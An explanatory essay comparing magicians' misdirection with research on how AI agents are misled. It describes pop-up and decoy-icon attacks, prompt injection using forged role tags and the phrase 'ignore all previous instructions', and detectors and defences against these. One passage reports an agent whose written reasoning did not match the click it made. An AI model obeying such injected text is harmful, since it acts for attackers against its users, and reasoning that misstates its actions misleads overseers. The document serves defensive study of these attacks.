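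The method depends on timing. Kuhn dropped the lighter while the audience watched him turn the cigarette, then dropped the cigarette as he revealed that the lighter was gone (Barnhart and Goldinger, *Blinded by magic*, 2014). The experiment mainly measured whether people saw the cigarette fall. The cigarette was moving against a dark background, so anyone attending to it should have seen it.

*Magic and Misdirection*, a later study of the cups-and-balls trick, reports that only two of the 20 spectators discovered how the cigarette vanished the first time they saw the trick, but all 20 had after a second viewing. The falling cigarette was about as conspicuous both times, so its salience can't explain the improvement. The difference was that the spectators now knew the cigarette was going to vanish. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a related finding from another trick, that people who know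 the general structure of an event are less likely to miss something unexpected in it.

Spectators who saw the drop had looked in much the same places as those who missed it, and gaze changed little between the two viewings. *The penny drops* reports that in both live and filmed tricks, the distance between a person's gaze and the critical event had no effect on whether they detected it. People can look at something without noticing it, and they can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention.

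Detection rates vary a good deal between versions of the trick. When Kuhn and his colleagues showed a film of it to 46 people, about half said they saw the drop, according to Live Science. Some might have guessed the method and then "remembered" seeing it. Kuhn and Findlay checked for this in *Misdirection, attention and awareness*, using a simpler trick in which only a lighter disappears. They concluded that people reported what they had seen rather than what they had worked out. People who noticed the drop also moved their eyes to it very soon afterwards, so gaze follows awareness, though it doesn't determine what a person becomes aware of.

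### The magician's gaze

Kuhn's trick doesn't show whether salience, curiosity or social cues drew people's attention away from the cigarette, because all three drew it to the same place. The lighter's disappearance was surprising, and it was also what a curious spectator would most want to understand. According to The Psychologist, the magician was also directing the audience's attention to his other hand.

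Cole and Millett separated the social cue from the movement by hiding the magician's head in one version of the French Drop, and that version fooled just as many people. But the French Drop seems to rely more on a false assumption about hands than on distraction, so the magician's gaze could still matter in a trick like the cigarette drop.

Gaze clearly matters in the vanishing ball illusion. Kuhn and Land, in *There's more to magic than meets the eye*, found that 63% of observers saw a ball rise from the magician's hand and disappear, although he had never let go of it. What they saw depended on cues to the ball's location, in particular the direction of his head. The magician's gaze is false evidence about where the ball is, rather than a lure that keeps people from seeing something else.

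A computer screen usually has no magician on it, but the text in a pop-up can still point somewhere.

### Pop-ups with instructions

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inserted pop-ups while agents worked through 50 desktop tasks and 72 website tasks. Each pop-up had a heading that summarised the user's request, such as "UPDATE USERNAME TO THOMAS", above an instruction to click at a particular place and a banner that read "OK". Some agents saw only a screenshot. Others saw numbered tags on the items they could click and received a text list of those items that included a description of the pop-up.

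The five models, which included GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the best available at the time. On average, they clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps that contained one, with rates from 62% to 100% depending on the model and setting. These models are now far out of date, so the rates are of historical interest. The variations on the attack are more useful because Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the pop-up at a time. They used GPT-4-Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the websites. The table shows how often the agent clicked each version of the pop-up.

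| Pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, tagged items | Websites, tagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Half the size | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| No text | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Heading guesses the user's request | 54% | 34% | 8% |
| Heading reads "VIRUS DETECTED" | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| Instruction gives a random target | 12% | 14% | 4% |

Halving the size made little difference, while removing the text almost eliminated the clicks. Visual capture does not easily explain this. It explains the last row even less well, because a pop-up that attracted clicks by its appearance should still attract them when its text gives the wrong coordinates. The agents seem to have read an instruction and followed it, even when the coordinates were wrong.

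Relevance to the task explains much of the rest. A heading based on a guess about the user's request was much less effective than one based on the request itself. But the screenshot-only agent clicked the virus warning 90% of the time, even though the warning had nothing to do with any task. Zhang and colleagues say this agent tended to "resolve" the alert before returning to its work. They suspect safety training on text protected the tagged agents, which also received the warning as text.

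There is also some evidence that the pop-ups simply distract agents. With blank pop-ups on screen, the tagged agents completed 38% of desktop tasks instead of 52% (seven fewer tasks) and 53% of website tasks instead of 64% (eight fewer), even though they hardly ever clicked the pop-ups. These counts are small, so the drops could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it resembles misdirection more than the clicks do, because the agent does worse at its own job without doing anything for the attacker.

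Zhang and colleagues also delayed the attack until after the seventh step. The click rate fell from 93.3% to 80.4% for the screenshot-only agent and from 91.8% to 88.1% for the tagged one. If novelty captures attention, we would expect the rate to rise, because a window that appears halfway through a job is more novel than one that has been there from the start. Zhang and colleagues think the record of earlier, undisturbed steps helped the agents. The delay also changed which screens the agents saw, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

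The agents' written reasoning doesn't always reveal a pop-up's influence. In one case, an agent correctly wrote that it would click the "From" box on an airline's website, but then clicked the spot given in the pop-up's instruction. Kuhn and Findlay had grounds for trusting their spectators' reports, and experimenters who rely on an agent's account of what it noticed need similar grounds.

### Tailored pop-ups and lookalike icons

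More recent attacks don't need to state coordinates. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyze the agent's current task and write a misleading pop-up to suit it. The agent could accept or reject what the pop-up offered. They ran each of 50 such tasks three times and counted the attack as successful if the agent clicked the option that indicated trust in any run.

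| Model | Tasks in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| OpenCUA (three sizes) | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44% |

Counting the worst of three runs raises all of these figures, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 rates, which Zhang and colleagues calculated per step. The gap between the two Claude models is still real, because the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded every time was 60 percentage points higher for Sonnet than for Opus. Newer models have replaced both.

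Ding and colleagues read the records to find out why. Opus considered where a window had come from, and in one case wrote "this is NOT a legitimate Chrome dialog" before dismissing it. Sonnet treated the windows as genuine system messages. Both models had evidently detected the pop-ups but interpreted them differently. Kuhn's spectators made the opposite kind of mistake from Sonnet's, because they missed the falling cigarette but would have understood it if they had seen it.

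Pop-ups can make agents fail even when there is no attacker. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added everyday nuisances to 369 desktop tasks. Ordinary pop-ups cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate computers, from 24.2% to 10.3%. Stray marks on the screen, like those a screensaver might leave, reduced it only to 23.3%, and subtitles to 22.8%. This suggests that visual clutter alone isn't the main problem, at least for this model. But an older model from the same family had about as large a drop in success rate from the marks as from the pop-ups.

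A pop-up may also cover a button, and closing it uses up one of a limited number of steps. The lower success rate therefore reflects both distraction and obstruction. Sun and colleagues did see agents click on pop-ups needlessly when the button they needed was fully visible, but the success rates don't measure how often this happened.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, avoided this problem by not covering the target. They took 885 screenshots, each with an instruction that called for one click, and pasted in harmless icons from real software. A language model that was given the correct answer proposed what each icon should look like and where it should go. A program then found the closest match in a large collection, rejecting any icon that overlapped the target too much or was nearly identical to it. The attack had up to five rounds of three attempts,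 and each later round built on the most promising result of the previous one.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues pasted random icons in random places. The table gives results for three of the 19 models they tested.

| Model | Missed the target, random icons | Missed the target, chosen icons | Clicked a chosen icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 22% | 15% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 33% | 24% |
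| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 52% | 23% |

The models almost never clicked random icons, even though the icons could be up to a fifth of the screen's width. When random icons caused an error, the agent usually clicked something that had been on the screen all along. An unexpected object can therefore cause an agent to make errors without attracting its clicks. To attract clicks reliably, an icon had to resemble the agent's target. In pilot tests, icons that looked unrelated to the target had no measurable effect.

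The chosen icons did better partly because the search learned from failed attempts and the random method didn't. A fairer comparison kept the search and the descriptions but put the icons in random places. With random placement, UI-TARS missed the target 27% of the time, down from 33%, and clicked an injected icon 16% of the time, down from 24%. Placing the icon near the target evidently helps the attack, but the icon's appearance contributes more.

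Yang and colleagues call this "distraction", which makes it sound more like Kuhn's trick than it is. A magician who wants people to look away from his lap can use anything interesting enough, even if it looks nothing like a cigarette. The injected icons work more like decoys, because the agent is looking for the right kind of thing and accepts a substitute.

### Size and colour against relevance

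To separate the effects of salience and relevance, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, came closest to doing this with pop-ups, although their main interest was a defence that rescales some of a model's layers. They made pop-ups in three sizes, with and without highlighting, and with text that was either related or unrelated to the user's request. They used about 200 screenshots for each of the 12 combinations. The model was supposed to close the pop-up. The table shows how often two older models failed to do so without any defence, averaged over the other conditions.

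| Pop-up | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 39% |
| Medium | 83% | 33% |
| Large | 88% | 34% |
| Not highlighted | 84% | 36% |
| Highlighted | 83% | 34% |
| Unrelated to the request | 81% | 31% |
| Related to the request | 85% | 39% |

Larger pop-ups caused more failures on Qwen, as attentional capture predicts, and size mattered more than relevance. On LLaVA, small pop-ups caused the most failures. Highlighting made no clear difference to either model. Only relevance affected both models in the same direction, by four points for Qwen and eight for LLaVA.

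These effects are modest, and they are hard to interpret because any action other than closing the pop-up counted as a failure. A model that ignored the pop-up and carried on with its task got the same score as one that clicked the malicious button. Capture by salience makes a prediction only about the clicks.

Salience affects an agent's choice much more when several items are acceptable. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of one item on shopping, travel and news pages without altering its text. They counted how often four agents clicked it, with 50 trials for each version. A coloured background raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging the item also raised the rate, while changes to the font or the colour of the text had no consistent effect.

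Since the item's meaning stayed the same, relevance can't explain these results. A magician who exposes more of one card to make a spectator choose it would have predicted the direction of the effect better than its details. A green background raised the click rate of one model, GLM-4.1V-9B, from 28% to 77%, but a purple one lowered it to 6%. Moving the item into a banner or the page header, where it might seem more prominent, made OpenAI's agent click it less. Yu and colleagues compare this to banner blindness, people's habit of ignoring the parts of a page where advertisements usually appear. They relied on earlier research for the human behavior and didn't show these pages to people.

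They also checked whether the agents mentioned the item in their reasoning, and concluded that the agents generally mentioned the most-clicked versions more often. That doesn't hold for GLM-4.1V-9B, which mentioned the green item in 40% of trials, slightly less often than the original, but clicked it almost three times as often. Colour can apparently make this agent click an item more often without mentioning it more often.

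The results may differ because the tasks differ. On a shopping page with several suitable laptops, nothing in the request favours one over another, so a bright background can determine which one the agent picks. An agent that has to change a username has a much stronger basis for choosing where to click, so a distraction is less likely to change its choice. If this explanation is right, size and colour should matter more as the user's request becomes vaguer, but none of these experiments varied how specific the request was.

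These experiments also didn't test novelty. An experimenter could do so by comparing an agent's response to a window it has seen repeatedly with its response to a window it is seeing for the first time, keeping the size and wording the same. The delayed pop-ups of 2024 came closest to such a test, and the results gave no evidence that a late surprise is more effective.

Relevance, on the other hand, affects even agents that only read text. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that type commands and read text in a terminal. The researchers hid unnecessary instructions in files or command output. One instruction, for example, was to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. MiniMax-M2.7 followed 12% of these instructions when they had no connection to the task, 32% when they matched the surrounding files, and 50% when they were closely related to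 the task. A second model showed the same trend. Both models were also 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow an unnecessary instruction when it was placed next to a useful hint.

More capable agents weren't reliably better at resisting unnecessary instructions. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but followed 73% of the unnecessary instructions it came across, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed nearly as many tasks and followed only 6%. In many cases, the agent used the hint, finished the user's task and also carried out the extra instruction, unlike Kuhn's spectators, who missed the cigarette because they were attending to the lighter. Relevance may have made the extra instruction look like part of the task without making it more noticeable.

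## Prompt injection: captured attention or mistaken authority

Most of the agents in the pop-up experiments seem to have clicked because they read an instruction. Agents also obey prompt injections in plain text, where there is no pop-up.

Researchers explain this in two main ways. One explanation is that the planted sentence draws the model's attention, in the technical sense, away from the user's request. This is the closest that research on agents comes to a literal claim of misdirection. The rival explanation is that the model mistakes a stranger's sentence for an order from someone entitled to give one. An attack should work better the more attention it draws if the first explanation is right, and the more it resembles text from a trusted source if the second is right.

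### A detector based on attention

A transformer computes its weighted averages in many parallel units called attention heads. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined these heads' weights at the last token of a prompt, just before the model starts to reply. When the prompt contained an instruction and some harmless text to process, certain heads put much of their weight on the instruction. When the text contained an injected instruction, the weight shifted to the injected one. Hung and colleagues called this the distraction effect and used it to build a detector for prompt injection.

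The detector relies on a focus score. For one head, let A(I) be the total weight on the user's instruction and A(D) the total weight on the data, which may contain an attack:

focus score = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

Hung and colleagues' paper gives a simpler formula, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) report in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the published code uses this ratio.

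Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. One head puts 0.45 of its weight on the request, 0.15 on the email and the remaining 0.40 on other tokens, such as the markers between messages. Its focus score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. An attacker then adds a line to the email that tells the model to forward the user's contacts. The head now puts 0.12 on the request and 0.36 on the email, so its score falls to 0.12/0.48, or 0.25.

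Most heads don't respond this clearly. To find the ones that do, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences, then made an attacked version of each by adding a crude order to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head only if its average score on the harmless sentences, minus four standard deviations, was above its average on the attacked ones plus four standard deviations. If the head in the example had a standard deviation of 0.05 in both sets, it would pass, because 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 and 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. With a standard deviation of 0.07, it would fail, because the two values would be 0.47 and 0.53. In Llama3-8B, about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed. The detector averages the scores of these heads and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

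Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of short prompts, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 using the three or so selected heads, but 0.82 using all of Llama3-8B's heads. Its scores with selected heads ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across five small models and two collections.

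Hung and colleagues also compared several styles of attack and found that the more successful styles left less attention on the user's instruction. This result is consistent with both misdirection and mistaken authority, because a model that is about to obey a sentence has to use that sentence, so its attention weights should move there whatever the reason for obeying. Similarly, a person who reads a stranger's note aloud looks at the note, whether it distracted them or they thought it came from their boss.

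### The retest on agent tasks

Hung and colleagues had used short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee tried the detector on the longer material that agents read, with the same five models and method of choosing attention heads. Their hardest test used the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in which injections appear in the results of an agent's tool calls.

| Test set | What the model reads | Average AUROC |
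|---|---|---|
| deepset | Short single prompts | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject | Emails sent to a simulated assistant | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | Results from simulated tools | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo | Long, structured tool results | 0.57 |

On AgentDojo, the detector was much better than guessing for only one model, Gemma 2 (0.83). For Qwen2-1.5B it scored 0.39, so it usually ranked the harmless input as more suspicious than the attack.

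The crude sentences used to choose the heads were only part of the problem. When Kawasaki and Lee chose the heads using AgentDojo examples, the average rose only to 0.62. They then tried a different method, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight. Apart from a small correction for stability, the weight is:

weight = (average focus score under attack − average focus score without attack) / (sum of the two variances)

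A negative weight means that the head's focus on the user's instruction falls during an attack, as the distraction effect requires, while a positive weight means that this focus rises. Attention Tracker ignores heads with positive weights, but AttnDA can use them, and it scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples.

In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads had positive weights on AgentDojo. These weights weren't all trivial, since they made up 27% of the total squared weight, compared with 1.3% on deepset and none on LLMail-Inject. In these heads, the user's request gained attention relative to the data, whereas it should have lost attention if the injection simply captured it.

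This result needs a larger replication. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples for both training and testing. When they resampled the training examples, about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign. They analysed individual heads only in Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, and the largest had nine billion parameters. AttnDA also did poorly on AgentDojo when its training examples came from elsewhere, averaging no more than 0.65. AgentDojo prompts did contain a detectable signal, but it differed from the one in short prompts.

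Kawasaki and Lee sorted the inputs by whether an attack was present, so an attack that the model ignored counted the same as one that it obeyed. If attention shifts mainly when an attack works, a test set with many failed attacks would make the detector look worse.

### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) separated the two. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and used another model to judge which worked. They then tested how well five internal signals distinguished each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC.

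| Detector and what it measures | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: shift of attention | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe: resemblance to a privileged message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe: signs that the model has met an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PIShield: signs that an injection is present | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
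| J-Lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace inside the model and is easy for the model to reject. On both models, Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that succeeded, so the shift of attention seems more closely connected with obeying an attack than with recognising one.

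The comparison with magic is awkward here because Kuhn's spectators missed the falling cigarette, whereas a successful injection gets more of the model's attention than a failed one. The user's request loses attention instead, though agents often complete it too.

Gupta and Tembey used one explicit prompt format, with the task and the external content clearly labelled, so their results don't show that Attention Tracker would do equally well on long agent tasks. They also replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The rewording presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which might have changed the internal signals directly. Still, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also linked attention to attack success in *IterInject*, where automatically refined attack strings received more attention in the model's middle-to-late layers.

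### Everything arrives as text

The case for mistaken authority starts with how language models receive instructions. David C made this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. SQL injection is an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form that should hold only data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data in one stream of text.

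David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. David C calls a model that can be misled like this an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. David C argues that because the confusion is inherent, developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should limit the damage it can do.

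This explains why injection is possible, but not why one attack works and another fails, since both arrive in the same stream. It could predict the results of individual attacks only if it included something that varies between them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that prompt injection depends on how much a text sounds like a trusted speaker. Developers put role tags around each part of a model's input to distinguish the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies and tool results. Training teaches the model to follow the user's instructions and to treat tool results as information. According to Ye and colleagues, the model identifies the speaker much more by style than by the tags.

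To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues next applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which marked everything as written by the user. The probe had learned only about tags, yet it responded to style. The model evidently represents text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way as text tagged as reasoning.

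In the test most relevant to injections, Ye and colleagues put user-written text from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Across four models, the probe still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being a tool result.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion predicts what an agent does. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different wrappers, including statements that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% when the probe rated it most like user text.

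The wrappers differed in other ways too, so resemblance to the user may not account for the whole increase. A second experiment controlled the content better. Ye and colleagues gave several OpenAI models, all now out of date, harmful requests accompanied by text that imitated the models' own reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the imitation to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered: absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. If the models had been weighing the argument, the plausible justifications should have worked clearly better. The results make more sense if the models mistook the text for conclusions they had already reached.

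### Loud orders and forged tags

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) comes closest to comparing attention-grabbing text with false authority. The ordinary attack opened with "IMPORTANT!!!" and told the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The ChatInject version kept those words but added forged role tags, so that the opening seemed to come from the developer and the malicious request from the user. Across six open models, the average success rate rose from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent.

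The ordinary attack, an order to ignore all previous instructions, is about as conspicuous as text can be, yet it nearly always failed on AgentDojo. If being conspicuous were enough to fool a model, the attack should have succeeded more often. Its wording may also have counted against it, because such an order is a well-known sign of an attack.

The differences between models also fit the authority explanation, though imperfectly. Grok-2's format has only weak boundaries between roles, so forged tags should give an attacker less authority there. On InjecAgent, the tags raised the attack success rate against Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%, while against GLM-4.5 they raised it from 0% to 57.3%. On AgentDojo, Grok-2 again had the smallest increase, but the attack success rate still tripled, from 6.1% to 19.3%. Forged tags in one model's format also worked on other models, which suggests that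 the tags don't have to match the target model's format exactly.

Chang and colleagues also tried a quieter attack, an invented conversation in which the malicious request seemed routine. Without forged tags, its average success rate was 20% on AgentDojo, four times that of the loud version, but only 8% on InjecAgent, about half that of the loud version, so loudness may help in some settings. With forged tags, the invented conversation succeeded much more often on both benchmarks.

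The experiment doesn't rule out captured attention, because the forged tags may draw attention too. They rarely appear in tool results, and a model learns in training that the text after them matters. A higher success rate could mean that the model treated the tags as genuine, that it attended more to the words after them, or both.

A simple ranking of authority also does not easily explain some results. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message but 53% of the time in retrieved text. A model that ranked its sources properly would be more easily swayed by the message, and one that ignored the tags should be about equally vulnerable to both. Perhaps models expect retrieved text to contain material they need for the answer, and so use it more readily. In that case, they are mistaken about what the text is for as well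 as who wrote it.

### Changing what the model attends to

Detectors can show that attention shifts when an attack succeeds, but not whether the shift causes the success. To find out, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the model still follows the injected instruction.

Chen and colleagues did this with 28 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking attention to the injected text in the middle-to-late layers changed the model's behaviour in nine cases, compared with four for earlier layers and three for later ones. The model therefore uses attention in the middle-to-late layers to follow some injections. But the result doesn't favour either explanation, because cutting off access to the injected text could stop the model from following it under both.

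Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, made a subtler change. They labelled each token as trusted or untrusted and gave every head a set of adjustable gates. A gate multiplies the weight on one kind of token by a number between 0 and 1, and the model then rescales the weights to sum to one. If a head puts equal weight on the user's request and an injected order, a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text raises the request's share from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Gates on other heads can stay open, so the model can still read the untrusted text and answer questions about it.

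Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates, which came to 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion. They then attacked the model with injections written by another model they had trained for the task. The gates cut the highest success rate from 99% to 1%, and from 97% to 10% in a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The models did almost as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's internals could still succeed, but needed about three times as much computation to break half the cases.

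These results are the best evidence that attention matters causally, because redistributing it was enough to stop most attacks. But the gates worked only because Shilov and colleagues gave the model information about which tokens to trust. According to Ye and colleagues, models fail to keep track of exactly this information. The gates may therefore have corrected a mistake about authority by redistributing attention.

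Other experiments show that the amount of attention can be a poor guide to its influence. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines jailbreaks, prompts in which users try to get around a model's safety rules. It reports that the text wrapped around a harmful request drew as much attention overall when the model refused as when it complied. Yet completely switching off certain attention heads made the model comply less often.

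*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports an experiment that planted a false belief about a request's topic directly in a model's activations. The model's attention to the true topic rose to between 2 and 3.5 times its normal level, but this attention no longer had its usual effect on the output. The result resembles Kuhn and Tatler's finding that people could look near the falling cigarette and still miss it. The comparison is limited because magicians can't plant beliefs by directly changing activity in a spectator's brain.

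Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the point at which a model commits to obeying an attack. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and attacked it with instructions to abandon that role. A simple classifier could usually detect an attack from the model's activations, from the first of its 36 layers onward. In runs where the model was obeying the attack, they then replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt with the average from runs where it had resisted. This made little difference up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from obeying in 90.5% of cases.

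Replacing only what the attention heads contributed at layer 24 worked in 21.4% of cases. Most of the signal had reached that layer from earlier ones, so a sudden shift of attention there can't be the whole explanation, though attention in earlier layers may have helped build the signal. The method was much less reliable outside this artificial setting. It worked about 12% of the time on more varied attacks, and no single replacement controlled the outcome in agent tasks.

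### Changing what counts as an instruction

In *CounterSteer* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove the mistake about authority instead. He compared a model's internal activations when it followed a planted instruction with those from closely matched cases in which it didn't. The average difference is a pattern of numbers that roughly represents "treat this as an instruction". He subtracted this pattern from the activations for every token in a tool's results, whether or not the results contained an attack.

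Removing the pattern cut the success rate of attacks across five models from between 21% and 100% to between 0% and 17%. Adding it made models follow injections more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate rose from 13.5% to 55.8%, whereas random patterns of the same size never raised it. The model could still use the tool's results for most ordinary tasks, although it lost more accuracy when it had to reason about them.

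This fits the authority explanation well, but the pattern isn't the same as a belief about who is speaking. Russinovich tested a separate signal that distinguishes users from tools and found that it affected obedience in one model but not in another. Ye and colleagues' probe may therefore measure a cause of obedience in some models and only a symptom in others.

Some injections also work without sounding like orders. A user might ask an agent to pay an invoice, and planted text might supply the attacker's account number, so the agent pays the attacker. The agent has followed a genuine instruction but accepted false information, so confusion about who is giving the orders doesn't fully explain its mistake. In one test, Russinovich's method resisted this kind of attack in only 13 of 18 cases.

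### A test that would separate them

At present, mistaken authority predicts more than captured attention does. An experimenter can change how much the planted text resembles a trusted speaker before seeing any results, and mistaken authority correctly predicts that more resemblance makes the attack more successful. It also predicted the effects of removing the style of reasoning and adding forged tags. Captured attention explains how a planted sentence could displace the user's request, but it can't predict which sentences will do so until someone has measured the attention weights. The obvious guess from magic, that louder text should work better, has little support so far. On AgentDojo, the one set of agent tasks where Kawasaki and Lee looked at individual heads and found a mixed pattern, many of the weights moved in the opposite direction from what captured attention predicts.

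A simple experiment could test loudness and authority together by using four versions of the same request: plain, loud, with forged tags, and loud with forged tags. Chang and colleagues tested only the two loud versions. Without the other two, nobody can tell how much the loud opening contributed, or whether it made the attack less effective by making it easier to recognize.

Even a clear result would not show whether false authority works by drawing attention. A token's influence depends on its value as well as its attention weight, which suggests examining the two separately. An injected order might succeed because it gets too much weight, or because its values mark it as something to obey. Russinovich's change to the tokens can affect both the weights and the values.

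An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by running a successful attack and recording all the attention weights. In a second run, the experimenter would subtract Russinovich's pattern from the tool's results but force the model to use the recorded weights. If the model stopped obeying the injected order, attention could not be the reason, because the model would be attending to the order as much as before. If it kept obeying, the subtraction must normally work by moving attention elsewhere. A third run would leave the tokens unchanged and impose the weights from a run in which the subtraction had stopped the attack. If the model then resisted, the captured-attention explanation would have much better support than it has now, particularly if the result held for the long tool results on which Attention Tracker failed.

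## Narrow tasks and unreported hazards

Pop-ups and injected instructions add something to what an agent sees, but magicians can also hide a method by giving the spectator a task. Agents nearly always have a task, so they might overlook things even when nobody is trying to fool them. Such an oversight could kill someone if the agent is reading a chest scan or driving a car.

### Keeping the spectator busy

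Kuhn and colleagues point out that spectators are likely to become suspicious if a magician tells them where to look. Asking them to shuffle some cards or write something down is safer, because the task holds their attention for an innocent reason. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* (Camí, Gomez-Marin and Martínez, 2020) describes a volunteer who has to find a chosen card in a shuffled deck while counting the cards to work out its position. Most people doing both at once wouldn't realise that the deck was in a special order or that some cards appeared twice. Even a very brief task can be enough. In an example from Alfred Binet, the performer suddenly asks a spectator, "Do you know how to count to sixty?" and peeks at a card while the spectator hesitates for a second.

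A task could make a person miss something in two ways. It might use up attention, in which case people should miss more during harder tasks. Or it might determine what the person treats as relevant, which psychologists call the attentional set. In that case, people should mostly miss things that don't resemble what they are looking for.

The best-known experiment on this tested both ideas. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed people a 75-second video of a team in white shirts and a team in black passing basketballs. Each person counted one team's passes. A woman in a gorilla suit or a woman with an open umbrella walked through the players for five seconds. Of the 192 people whose results counted, 46% didn't notice her. The experimenters asked four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the person had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella walk across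 the screen, and the later questions hardly changed anyone's answer. In an older version of the experiment, people who watched without counting always noticed the umbrella woman.

Half the viewers had the harder task of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. Of these, 45% noticed the intruder, compared with 64% of those who kept a single count. The difference came mostly from videos in which the players were partly transparent. With ordinary footage, the rates were 62% for the harder task and 71% for the easier one, a difference that could be due to chance.

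Which team people watched had a larger effect. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people watching the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those watching the white team. The umbrella woman's pale clothes matched neither team, and about as many people noticed her whichever team they watched. Some magic tricks work similarly. *The role of audience participation and task relevance on change detection* (Smith, 2015) cites earlier research which found that people watching a trick fail to notice an object change when the changed feature is irrelevant to their task.

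Warning people to expect surprises doesn't help much. *But Did You See the Gorilla* describes a sequel that Simons made in 2010 for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events.

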